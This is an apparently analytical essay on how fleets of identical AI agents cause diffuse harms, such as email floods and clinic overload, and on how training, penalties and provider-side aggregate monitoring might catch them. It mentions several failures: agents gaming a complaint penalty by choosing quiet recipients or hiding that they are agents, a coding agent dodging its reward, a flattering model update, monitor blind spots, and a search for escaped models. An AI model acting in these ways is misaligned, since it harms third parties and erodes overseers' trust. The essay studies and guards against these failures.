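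The record of an interaction sometimes contains a clue to the harm. A long wait on a clinic's phone line suggests that many others are calling, and a website may return an error indicating that it is getting too many requests. A reward model could learn to give lower scores to agents that persist after such signs. Email gives the sender much less evidence, because a firm that has stopped answering enquiries looks the same as one that is fully booked. If the harm is a slow loss of trust, the clue may appear months after the run.

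Ordinary training also treats runs as separate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer typically draws each request from a dataset, and the model's answer to one request doesn't determine the next. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the underlying methods to control problems, where theoretical guarantees depend on an environment whose behaviour doesn't change over time. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot explaining photosynthesis, but less so for an agent whose emails this week affect how firms treat next week's emails.

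### When every user is right to want more

So far the judges have lacked information. Users can also have all the relevant information and still give ratings that lead to a bad total. Suppose removal firms have time to prepare three quotes per customer between them, and choose at random which enquiries to answer. The table gives the average number of quotes that one customer gets:

| | Everyone else's agent emails 3 firms | Everyone else's agent emails 10 firms |
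|---|---|---|
| Own agent emails 3 firms | 3 quotes | 0.9 quotes |
| Own agent emails 10 firms | 10 quotes | 3 quotes |

Ten emails get this customer more quotes than three, whatever the other agents do. A user who compares the two runs will prefer ten, and a reward model trained on such comparisons will score ten higher. But training changes all the agents at once. When they all send ten emails, every customer gets three quotes, the same number as if they had all sent three, and firms have seven more enquiries per customer to handle. The same customers might reasonably vote to limit every agent to three emails. That vote is consistent with their ratings because the limit would change how all the agents behave, while the ratings compare runs in which the other agents' behaviour is fixed.

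Testing the new agent on real users might not reveal the problem. A typical test gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. If 1% of customers get the ten-email agent, they receive about 9.8 quotes each, while the rest receive about 2.9. The new version looks much better in the test, even though every customer would get three quotes after a full release.

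Companies rely on such tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, along with other changes that each looked beneficial but may have done harm in combination. The small group of test users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Unlike in the removal example, the flattery affected the same people who gave the ratings. If their ratings did not reflect a change in their own conversations, such ratings are even less likely to reflect the time that strangers lose.

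### Complaints come late and from somewhere else

Third parties do complain, but seldom in a form that a developer can use for training. Rob Pike complained about an agent's email in a public post, and Jeff Sebo told a journalist about emails that had arrived over a week, but neither complaint was attached to the run that caused it. By contrast, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent made by Cursor, an AI coding company, usually gets feedback from users within an hour of suggesting an edit. The company can release a retrained version every five hours. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to model even when they come from a company's own users.

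Darapaneni and colleagues argue that liability can make someone bear the cost of an externality only if the harm can be traced to an actor. In their example, an agent places a harmful order that has several causes, including a vendor's web page, the model that followed it and the person or firm that let the agent place orders. Their remedy is a record that links each decision to the actions that followed.

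Such a record would have helped with the emails to Sebo, but it wouldn't have shown which run to rate lower. If the fortieth email prompts the complaint, the other 39 contributed just as much to it. When harm occurs only past a threshold, as at the overloaded museum site, there may be no right answer about which run to rate lower.

Traced complaints would still be useful because, unlike ratings, they can reflect the number of emails sent. If recipients complain more often as volume rises, and the developer deducts each complaint from the score of the run that prompted it, the average deduction also rises. But the deduction would track the average harm per email, so it would be too small wherever each additional email does more harm than the last. It would also miss the harm to people who delete an email without complaining.

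*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) recommends that people report their own experiences of an AI system, and argues that somebody has to combine the reports before anyone can act on them. Combining them removes the need to decide which run to blame, because the combined reports are evidence about a whole fleet of agents. A developer then has to decide what that evidence implies for the score of a single run.

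### What a model's average impact leaves out

Recent theoretical work does include people who never rate anything. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each action by a list of features φ(x, y) and each person i by a list of weights θᵢ for how much that person likes or dislikes each feature. The model faces many requests, each with two possible actions. For each request, the paper subtracts the second action's features from the first's and multiplies the difference by p − ½, where p is the probability that the model picks the first action. The average over all requests is the model's impact, ψ. Person i's welfare, relative to a model that chooses by coin toss, is then θᵢ·ψ, the sum of each weight times the matching part of ψ.

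The removal errand can be described by two features, quotes for the customer and minutes of the firms' time. If every firm replies, emailing ten firms instead of three adds 7 quotes and 70 minutes. Compared with a coin toss between the two options, a model that chooses ten firms 90% of the time has an impact of (0.9 − 0.5) × (7, 70) = (2.8, 28). A customer who values each quote at $5 gains $14, and the firms, at 40 cents a minute, lose $11.20. Customers' ratings would reflect only the gain, while this calculation also includes the firms' loss.

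In this framework, it also matters who gives the ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training requests have the same distribution as the real ones, ordinary training on pooled ratings has the same impact as picking a rater at random for each request and doing what that rater would choose. This procedure leaves out a removal firm that gives no ratings.

The paper defines two kinds of alignment externality. Person i's *participation alignment externality* on person m is the change in m's welfare when the developer includes i's data, or θₘ·(ψ − ψ₋ᵢ), where ψ and ψ₋ᵢ are the impacts of the model trained with and without i's data. The *marginal alignment externality* is the effect of giving slightly more weight to one person's answer to one request. After ordinary training, the marginal effects on total welfare average to zero, but giving more weight to an individual answer can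 still raise or lower total welfare. If the developer had weighted the answers to maximise welfare, each marginal effect would be zero.

These are externalities of people's data. They differ from the harm of an unwanted email, although that harm also appears in the recipient's θᵢ·ψ. A designer can protect recipients by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Under ordinary training, some of them were worse off than with a coin toss. Welfare floors limited the harm but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more.

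The framework can't represent congestion, because ψ is an average over separate requests and no term depends on how the model answers two requests together. On the clinic's phone line, each call adds one second to the wait of every other call. If 200 patients' agents each phone with probability p, the expected total wait is 200 × 199 × p², or 39,800p², seconds. Raising p from zero to a half adds 9,950 seconds, and raising it from a half to one adds 29,850. In the framework, both increases in p must change each person's welfare by the same amount, because welfare is linear in p.

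Adding more features wouldn't fix this, since each would still describe one request and one action. The request could include the length of the queue, but the framework takes the mix of requests as given, and here that length depends on how often the same model phones. The framework works well for harms proportional to the number of acts, such as the time people spend deleting unwanted emails.

### Charging each message a penalty

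A developer can have a judge or a written rule subtract a fixed penalty λ for every message, without waiting for ratings to reveal the harm. The score becomes r(x, y) − λk(y), where k(y) is the number of messages in the run. A program can read this count from the record without error, so noise and the judge's indifference to strangers are no longer problems.

This can work well in the removal errand. Suppose the first quote is worth $40 to the customer and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. If every firm replies and there is no charge, the agent emails all ten firms, although the tenth quote is worth only 8 cents. A quote that takes ten minutes to prepare costs the firm about $4.17 at $25 an hour. With λ set to that amount, the agent stops after four firms, because the fourth quote is worth $5 and the fifth only $2.50.

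But no rating of a run could have supplied the $4.17 figure. When harm is proportional, as it is here, the developer only needs to ask a sample of firms how long a quote takes. For harms that aren't proportional, the developer also needs to know the total.

In a simple example, an editor's first unsolicited email of the day does one cent of harm by taking up attention, the second does two cents, and so on. Three hundred agents could each send one email, with benefits to their principals ranging from one cent to $3.00 in one-cent steps. Without a charge, all 300 write, and the last email does $3.00 of harm. A developer who measures this and sets the charge, λ, at $3.00 stops every email, including many that were worth sending. If the developer then measures the harm with the inbox empty and lowers the charge to match, it falls to one cent and 299 agents write again. The right charge is $1.50,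 at which 150 agents write and the last email does $1.50 of harm. The developer has to find it by measuring repeatedly and adjusting gradually, because the right charge depends on the number of emails sent, which changes with each adjustment.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, within their framework, a developer can enforce a limit on harm by adding a weight to the training objective. The weight is zero when the limit makes no difference. Otherwise, it generally equals the total welfare people would gain from loosening the limit slightly. By the same logic, a charge per request on a museum's ticket site is pointless when traffic is far below capacity but valuable when the site is close to failing.

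A badly set charge can also change behaviour in unexpected ways. Cursor based part of its coding agent's reward on the edits it made, and the agent incurred no penalty for code it didn't write. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking a question is often sensible, so a judge reading one conversation might have approved. Jackson and colleagues caught the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code overall, and then changed the reward. An agent facing a charge per email might similarly send one email to ten recipients or phone instead, so the charge would have to count recipients and cover other channels.

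Developers already choose how much weight to give each reward by trial. Han and colleagues tried two weights for heart reactions, and the larger one increased hearts by 28% but reduced helpfulness more than the smaller one did. They could see this trade-off because they scored helpfulness separately. Developers have no such score for removal firms' time until somebody measures it.

A flat ban avoids the measurement because it works as an unlimited penalty. AI Village's instruction not to send unsolicited email was a sensible response to agents emailing thanks to strangers, but it would also stop every enquiry to a removal firm. A rule that lets an agent contact three firms per errand is less drastic, but somebody has to choose the number, and the right one depends on how many other people are moving house. If nobody has measured that, a judge or the agent itself could try to estimate how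 many other agents probably have the same errand.

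## Should a model weigh the effect of all its copies acting alike, and can it be trained to?

A judge who gives the removal errand full marks may be right. If a firm would have been just as busy without one email, that email made nobody worse off, and the same is true of each of the others. On this view, the ratings contain no error for a developer to correct, however bad the total harm is. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly with examples about torture, voting and meat.

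### Can a harmless act be wrong?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but ends the day in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

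This is hard to deny about torture, which has no benefits to weigh against the pain. An enquiry to a removal firm does have a benefit, and the first thousand enquiries of the season belong to the same set as the last thousand. An agent deciding whether to send three emails or ten needs to know how much each one adds to the total harm.

Shelly Kagan offered a way to work this out in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. Kagan argued that pains too small to notice work the same way, since at some turn of the switch the victim must start to report feeling worse. The first section's estimate of 50 cents in expected harm from one more request to the museum's ticket site rests on the same reasoning.

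That result depends on how uncertain the total is. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson pointed out that real supply chains contain slack, so one shopper's chance of triggering anything may be far smaller than Kagan's example suggests. Suppose the museum's traffic per minute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 requests. The site still fails above 1,000 requests per minute, and failure costs $500.

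| Average requests per minute | Chance that one more request takes the site down | Its expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | $3.99 |
| 900 | 0.1% | 54 cents |
| 750 | 3 in 100 million | 0.0015 cents |

Someone who knows that the site usually has a quarter of its capacity free can load the page with a clear conscience. Kagan's method is still correct in this case, but it gives an expected harm of almost zero, which was the point of the objection.

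In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argued that some cases may have no threshold. If there is no exact turn of the switch at which the pain gets worse, we can't multiply a small probability of crossing a threshold by the harm of crossing it. Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. A person may then have a reason to hold back while it is still undecided whether the total will become harmful. This explains why restraint isn't pointless, but not how much restraint is enough.

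### One decision for all the copies

These arguments all concern separate people making separate choices. Now suppose that the museum's average of 750 requests a minute comes from 250 people and 500 agents running on one model, and that an update makes each agent load the page twice rather than once. One extra request on its own has an expected harm of 0.0015 cents, so all 500 seem to cost less than a cent. But because they arrive together, traffic rises to about 1,250 requests a minute, the site almost certainly goes down, and the museum loses $500. That is $1 per extra request, about 67,000 times the expected harm of one alone.

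So the slack that Budolfson describes protects a site against one more visitor, but it may not protect the site when a whole fleet changes its behavior. For the developer, the philosophical puzzle largely disappears, because releasing the update is a single act with a large effect, and one can object to it without a theory of negligible acts.

It is less clear how one run of the model should reason. Under causal decision theory, a run should consider only what its own choice causes, which doesn't include the choices of the other 499 runs. Under evidential decision theory, it should also consider what its choice is evidence for, and a run that decides to load the page twice has strong evidence that the others will too. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, but a developer doesn't have to settle that to decide which policy would be best for the fleet and train the model to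 follow it.

A policy can include chance, so copies that follow the same policy don't all have to do the same thing. If each of the 40 agents that crowded into one clinic in the earlier example had tossed a coin instead, two or three patients would have missed out on average, rather than 20. Thinking about one's copies can backfire, though, as it did when a warning about other drivers sent nearly all the GPT agents down one road.

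### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a similar instruction. Askell and colleagues tell the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so the model should probably answer. Other tasks could be so dangerous that it should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse its help.

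The users in that exercise have different intentions. In the removal errand, all 1,000 users mean well, and the problem is that their agents send 10,000 emails in total. The exercise could cover this case too if the model added up the effects of its answers as well as asking who might be sending the request. The chemicals example doesn't require that step, so it is unclear whether a model trained on such examples would take it.

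Other passages support different conclusions about diffuse harm. Askell and colleagues warn that a model operating at scale can duplicate its errors across conversations, and they hold it to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user asks it to do. A customer who asks for "some quotes" hasn't asked for ten emails, so the number is the model's own choice and the higher standard should apply. But their list of considerations also includes the counterfactual impact of the model's action, which is close to nothing for one email among ten million. A torturer in Parfit's example could likewise argue that his own act makes almost no difference.

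OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), asks for extra care with acts that can be difficult or impossible to reverse, and gives sending an email as an example. It also describes three broad kinds of risk, in which a model pursues the wrong goal, makes a mistake in carrying out the task, or follows a harmful instruction. An agent that emails ten removal firms does none of these. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that agents should fill in missing details themselves, which would include how many firms to contact, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

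OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it aims to help models use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care, another of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms.

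Considering foreseeable consequences may not help much here, since the foreseeable consequence of one enquiry is that a firm reads it and perhaps wins a job. Social norms look more promising, because many people ask about three firms for a quote, and a model that did the same would limit the total number of enquiries without needing an estimate of it. But this custom developed among people who wrote their own enquiries. If delegation leads three times as many people to ask for quotes, firms will get three times as many enquiries even if everyone follows the norm.

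In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that in many of the added examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An errand in which each act is acceptable but their total effect isn't would make a better example.

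### What if everyone did that?

People often object to an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Philosophers and psychologists call this universalisation. In one story from *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), a fisherman wants to use a new hook that catches far more fish. The lake can withstand a few such hooks, but the fish will die out if many people use them. Participants judged using the hook less acceptable when many other fishermen were interested in it than when few were, although a single hook did no lasting damage in either case. Children's judgements showed a similar pattern.

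These participants considered only the people who would want to use the hook, not literally everyone. A test based on what would happen if everyone did the same thing would rule out far too much. If everyone in a city tried to eat at the same small restaurant tonight, the result would be chaos, but an agent can still reasonably book a table there. It is more useful to ask how many others are likely to have the same errand.

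Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested universalisation on language models in a set of simulations called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a resource and decide each month how much to take. In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty it in the third.

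Most of the models failed to sustain the shared resource. Only the largest and most powerful ever did, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was essential to success. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's prompt, and the groups sustained the resource for significantly longer. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the sentence told each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the shared resource would decrease the following month.

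The stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence gave the agents the result of a calculation as well as a reason to care about it. The reproducibility study found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. That suggests the smaller models had trouble predicting the effect of their combined catch. An agent writing to removal firms is in a worse position than either group, because it can't observe the state of the shared resource and doesn't know how many other agents are using it.

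Those were the models of 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do the arithmetic easily. More recent work has mostly turned to the rules that govern groups of agents. Dante (2025) compared agents with and without a way to impose sanctions, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined reputation, and Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) examined elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that govern themselves in a GovSim commons. All of these arrangements suit small groups that meet repeatedly. Agents acting for a million strangers who are moving house can't elect a leader or track one another's reputations, so a rule that each copy can follow alone is still more relevant to them.

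### Rewarding what one agent adds

A prompt can remind a model to think about others, but training could make the habit more reliable. Researchers who train groups of agents have a standard way to do this, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed at NASA around 2000. Let z be everything that all the agents do, and let G(z) measure how well things go for everyone together. The difference reward for agent i is

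Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in its behaviour that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. Rewarding every agent with G itself would also point them in the right direction, but one agent's contribution would then be lost among the effects of all the others. Subtracting G(z₋ᵢ) removes most of that noise.

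For example, each call to the clinic's phone line adds one second to every other caller's wait. Suppose that getting through is worth 300 seconds of waiting to each patient, and that 200 patients' agents could phone. If n of them call, the total gain is G(n) = 300n − n(n − 1). Each caller gains 300 − (n − 1), and the nth call adds D = G(n) − G(n − 1) = 300 − 2(n − 1) to the total.

| Calls | Caller's own gain | Difference reward D | Total G |
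|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 251 | 202 | 12,550 |
| 100 | 201 | 102 | 20,100 |
| 150 | 151 | 2 | 22,650 |
| 200 | 101 | −98 | 20,200 |

D is the caller's benefit minus the marginal harm, which includes the caller's own wait. It reaches zero at 151 calls, where G is highest, and is negative after that. Every caller still has a net benefit at 200 calls, so ratings from patients would never discourage a call.

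Wolpert and Tumer's agents learn separately, so one of them can stop phoning while the others carry on. Training can't change one copy of a model in this way, because all the copies share the same parameters. A score of −98 means only that G would rise if there were one call fewer. If all 200 copies get that score and the developer responds by teaching the model never to phone, G falls from 20,200 to zero.

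The two signals are related, however. Suppose the model's policy is to phone with probability p. The expected total is then

G(p) = 60,000p − 39,800p²,

and its slope is 60,000 − 79,600p. When every copy phones, p is 1 and the slope is −19,600, which is exactly 200 times −98. Adding up the difference rewards therefore gives the right direction for a small change in the policy. A developer who lowers p a little, recalculates and repeats will arrive at about 0.75, which means roughly 151 calls and a total of about 22,600.

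Small steps don't work when there is a threshold. At 1,500 requests a minute, removing one copy doesn't save the museum's site, so D contains no harm. A small cut in p wouldn't save the site either. Only a cut of a third or more would keep it up and save the $500, and the developer has to compare whole policies to discover that.

### Training on complaints and in simulated crowds

A provider could compare whole policies by trying them in different places. For example, all its agents in 50 towns could email three removal firms per customer, while all its agents in another 50 towns email ten. The provider could then compare how many complaints the firms make, how long they spend on quotes, and how many quotes customers get. This avoids the flaw in testing a new version on a small share of users, but it gives only one result per town. A hundred results may be enough to choose between two versions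 or to set a charge per email, but they are far too few to train a model on directly.

Complaints about individual runs are more plentiful, but an agent penalised for each complaint can reduce complaints without reducing harm. It could learn to pick recipients who seldom complain, or to write so that people don't realise an agent is contacting them. A developer who penalises complaints would need a separate, strict rule requiring the agent to disclose that it is an agent.

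*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers usually train and test models against a world that doesn't respond to them, whereas real people, institutions and other AI systems adapt. In its hypothetical example, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to get more seats for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are supposedly full, although each system has done exactly what its objective required. The paper recommends testing models alongside others that adapt to them. Simulation allows developers to repeat such tests many times.

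For the removal errand, a developer could simulate a season in one town. The model would act for several hundred customers at once, and simulated firms with limited time would stop answering as their inboxes filled. The developer would then score the season as a whole, including the firms' time, and use difference rewards to work out each run's contribution. Varying the number of customers between seasons would encourage the model to infer that number from whatever clues it has, such as the date or a run of slow replies.

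Whoever builds the simulation has to decide how its firms behave, and real firms may behave differently. Trivedi and colleagues describe the general kind of such adaptations as predictable, though the details are uncertain. If that's right, a developer could use a simulation to teach a model that firms stop answering when they get too many enquiries, but not to find out whether this happens at 50 a week or 500.

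What goes into G matters just as much, because better cooperation among an agent's copies is good for third parties only if the reward includes their interests. If G counts only the customers' savings, copies that train together might learn to act as a cartel and force the firms' prices down. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication.

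A developer could also teach the idea directly. In a post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training it on demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The company used documents in line with its constitution, good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. It measured the results with honeypots, situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Overusing a commons is different, because no single run looks like misbehaviour. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of these methods makes agents more restrained on ordinary tasks.

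### The price of guessing wrong

Even a perfectly trained model would have to guess how many of its copies have the same errand. On the clinic's phone line, the best probability of calling is 300/(2(N − 1)) for N copies, or 1 if that is smaller. With 400 copies, it is about 38%. If the model assumes there are 400 copies when there are 100, the copies call for only about 38 patients, and the total benefit is about 9,900 instead of the 20,100 they would get if all of them phoned. If it assumes 100 when there are 400, all 400 phone and the total is −39,600, when about 22,600 was possible.

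In this example, underestimating the crowd is much worse than overestimating it. That doesn't justify always assuming a large one, because most errands have no crowd, and a model that hesitated over each of them would be tiresome to use. Askell and colleagues insist that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. The failings they list include citing possible but highly unlikely harms, and doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. By that standard, an agent that stops after three firms should say so and offer to write to more. Many customers will accept, which weakens the policy, though probably not all will.

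A rule that allows for urgent need has a similar problem. Agents could reasonably check for cancellations more often for a student nurse who needs to pass a driving test before a hospital placement. But a model usually can't verify what its users tell it, and once people learn that claiming urgency gets them more checks, many will claim it.

Restraint also puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to a group that had been sharing successfully, inequality rose and cooperation sometimes collapsed. In the removal errand, users might leave a restrained agent because it gets them fewer quotes. Suppose the firms again have time for only three quotes per customer. If half the customers use an agent that emails three firms and the other half use one that emails ten, customers of the restrained agent get about 1.4 quotes each and the rest get about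 4.6. If the restrained agent's share of customers grows to 90%, its customers get 2.4 quotes each and the rest get 8.1.

The firms benefit from the start, since at an equal split they receive 6.5 enquiries per customer instead of ten. But at any market share, the restrained agent's customers get less than a third as many quotes as other customers, so they remain just as tempted to switch as its share grows. The developer's best way to keep them may be to make each enquiry more likely to get a reply. An agent that first checks which firms cover the route and have the date free could get more replies from three emails than a careless one gets from ten.

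## What can a provider see across all the agents it serves?

An agent has to guess how many of its copies have the same errand, but the provider that runs the model could count them. When an agent phones a clinic, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request to dial a particular number. The provider's servers generate this request and those of every other agent that uses its models. Nobody else has such a wide view. The user sees one errand, and a rater sees the record of one run. The clinic's receptionist can tell that the clinic is getting many calls, but not whether the callers' agents all run on one company's models.

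### From tool calls to an alert

Aggregate monitoring means counting or summarising what a whole fleet does, instead of judging one run at a time. To catch a diffuse harm, a provider could do it in five steps:

1. Record each tool call, with its time and the account behind it.
2. Extract the kind of act and its destination, so that two ways of writing one phone number count as the same place.
3. Count the acts, and the different users behind them, for each destination and period.
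4. Compare each count with the usual level or with what the destination can handle.
5. Send an alert to people who can act on it.

Suppose a small clinic usually gets about 12 calls a day from one provider's agents. One Monday, after a local news site reports that the clinic is taking new patients, the agents of 400 different users each make one reasonable call to it, spread evenly from 8am to 4pm. Each call takes a receptionist four minutes, so the clinic's two receptionists can answer only 240 calls that day, even if nobody else phones.

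A provider can easily measure a destination's usual traffic, but a rise above that level is a poor alarm by itself. If the provider tracked a million destinations and ordinary variation triggered each alarm one day in a thousand, it would get 1,000 false alerts a day. Many real surges are also harmless. A large hotel, for example, can take 400 extra calls. Comparing traffic with capacity is a better test, but the provider seldom knows how many receptionists a clinic has. It might estimate capacity from the calls. If agents used to wait two minutes on hold and now wait 25, the line is overloaded.

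If the provider sets the alarm at 120 calls, half the clinic's estimated capacity, the count reaches it at about 10.24am, with 280 calls still to come. The alert could list the clinic's number, the 120 calls, the usual 12, the hold times and the operators involved. If 90 of the calls came through one health app, the alert should go to the app's maker as well as the provider's own staff. The counting period also matters, because a count that the provider checks only at midnight would come too late, while a five-minute count would show about four calls, too few to stand out.

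### Counting approximately

A large provider could keep an exact count of phone calls. Page loads are harder to count, because there may be billions of them across many servers, and the provider needs fresh counts for every period. Sampling saves work but misses small destinations. A sample of one call in 128, the rate that Wikimedia's engineers first used during their outage, would include about three of the clinic's 400 calls.

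A better method is the count-min sketch, which Graham Cormode and S. Muthukrishnan published in 2005. The system might keep five rows of a million counters, all starting at zero. When an agent phones a number, five fixed scrambling rules turn that number into five positions, one in each row, and the system adds 1 to the counter at each position. To estimate the clinic's total, the system looks up the clinic's five counters and takes the smallest value. Other phone numbers share the counters, so a value can be too high but never too low.

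With 20 million calls a day, each box contains an average of 20 calls to other places. The clinic's 400 calls would probably give a reading between 400 and 420, and the chance of a reading more than 54 too high is under 1%. All five million boxes fit in about 20 megabytes, and servers can combine their counts by adding up matching boxes. The method can't tell a clinic with three calls from one with none, but neither clinic needs an alert.

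The provider also needs to know whether 400 calls came from 400 users or from one faulty agent. To estimate the number of users, the system converts each user's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for that user. For each busy destination, it keeps only the 100 smallest distinct numbers, so repeat calls from the same user don't change the result. If 400 users' numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hundredth smallest will be near 0.25, and dividing 100 by 0.25 gives an estimate of about 400 users. The typical error is just under 10%.

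### Monitoring that looks for a culprit

The best-documented system for studying use across many accounts is Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how a model reads a sample of conversations and writes a short description of each, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and summary. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

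Researchers tested Clio on 19,476 conversations they had generated on known topics. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a second set about harmful topics, partly because those conversations were of lower quality. People who checked 200 real conversations found 96% of the descriptions accurate.

Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. So a provider can find a pattern that is invisible in any one record. But the investigators were still looking for a culprit, and the 400 callers to the clinic have no connection with one another.

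Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a system for monitoring agents that operate a computer. They set out to catch behaviour that looks harmless in one interaction but does harm in aggregate. Their example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by clicking on adverts, though a single click could equally be part of a software test. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, and staff review the most worrying reports.

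Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The post gives no error rate for the final verdicts on users. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the team had seen was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The second round of summaries usually covers one user at a time, so it is suited to detecting a click farm, but for the removal errand it would report only one user's ten polite emails.

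The largest published search also judged runs separately. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review while looking for models that had reached the open internet. It didn't find an incident from January until August. Counting phone calls is much easier than deciding whether a model misbehaved, so an alert by mid-morning is technically realistic. But a search months later can't help the clinic, so the provider has to count the calls as they happen.

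### Monitoring that adds up ordinary acts

Anthropic has also published figures on ordinary use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on the company's models. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, though the company considers such estimates too high. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

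Anthropic found these figures reassuring, and for serious single errors they are. But a small share of calls can still add up to a large diffuse harm. If a fleet makes a billion tool calls a month, 0.8% is eight million irreversible acts. The study also had Claude score each call's risk from 1 to 10 by what could happen if it went wrong. A correct, polite call to a clinic would get a low score however many similar calls the clinic received. If the study sampled one call in a thousand, probably none of the clinic's 400 calls would be in the sample.

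Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) counts ordinary use by topic. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) also sorted conversations by topic, and an academic study that year did something similar with data from the AI search company Perplexity. Google researchers have worked on grouping conversations with stronger privacy guarantees in *Urania* (2025) and *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026).

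Providers have published counts of innocent use, by topic and by kind of act. None of these studies counts acts by destination, the count that would reveal the overloaded clinic. Some providers may well make this count privately, since it would also help them catch fraud and attacks on websites.

Asking a model to describe harm across many conversations creates its own errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. A provider that asked what burden each errand placed on outsiders would therefore get a burden every time, unless it allowed "none" as an answer. The appendix's instructions for labelling groups also slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm. Counting calls to a phone number avoids these errors because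 it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

### What the provider can't see

A provider sees the tool call but often not what happens next. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, for example, the customer's own software carries out every click and keystroke, on machines the customer controls. The tool call may specify only a click at a certain point on the screen. To learn which clinic's booking page was open, the provider would have to read the screenshot. The provider also can't always tell whether an action was real. In the autonomy study, Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

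Operators can also define tools that hide the destination. A provider that sees a call to "book appointment, clinic 8841" can't tell which clinic that is without the operator's list. A call to "send message to list 7" looks like one act, but the operator's software may then email 500 people. Users can be just as hard to identify. If the operator doesn't pass on an identifier for each user, all 400 callers look like one customer, and a provider can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same run.

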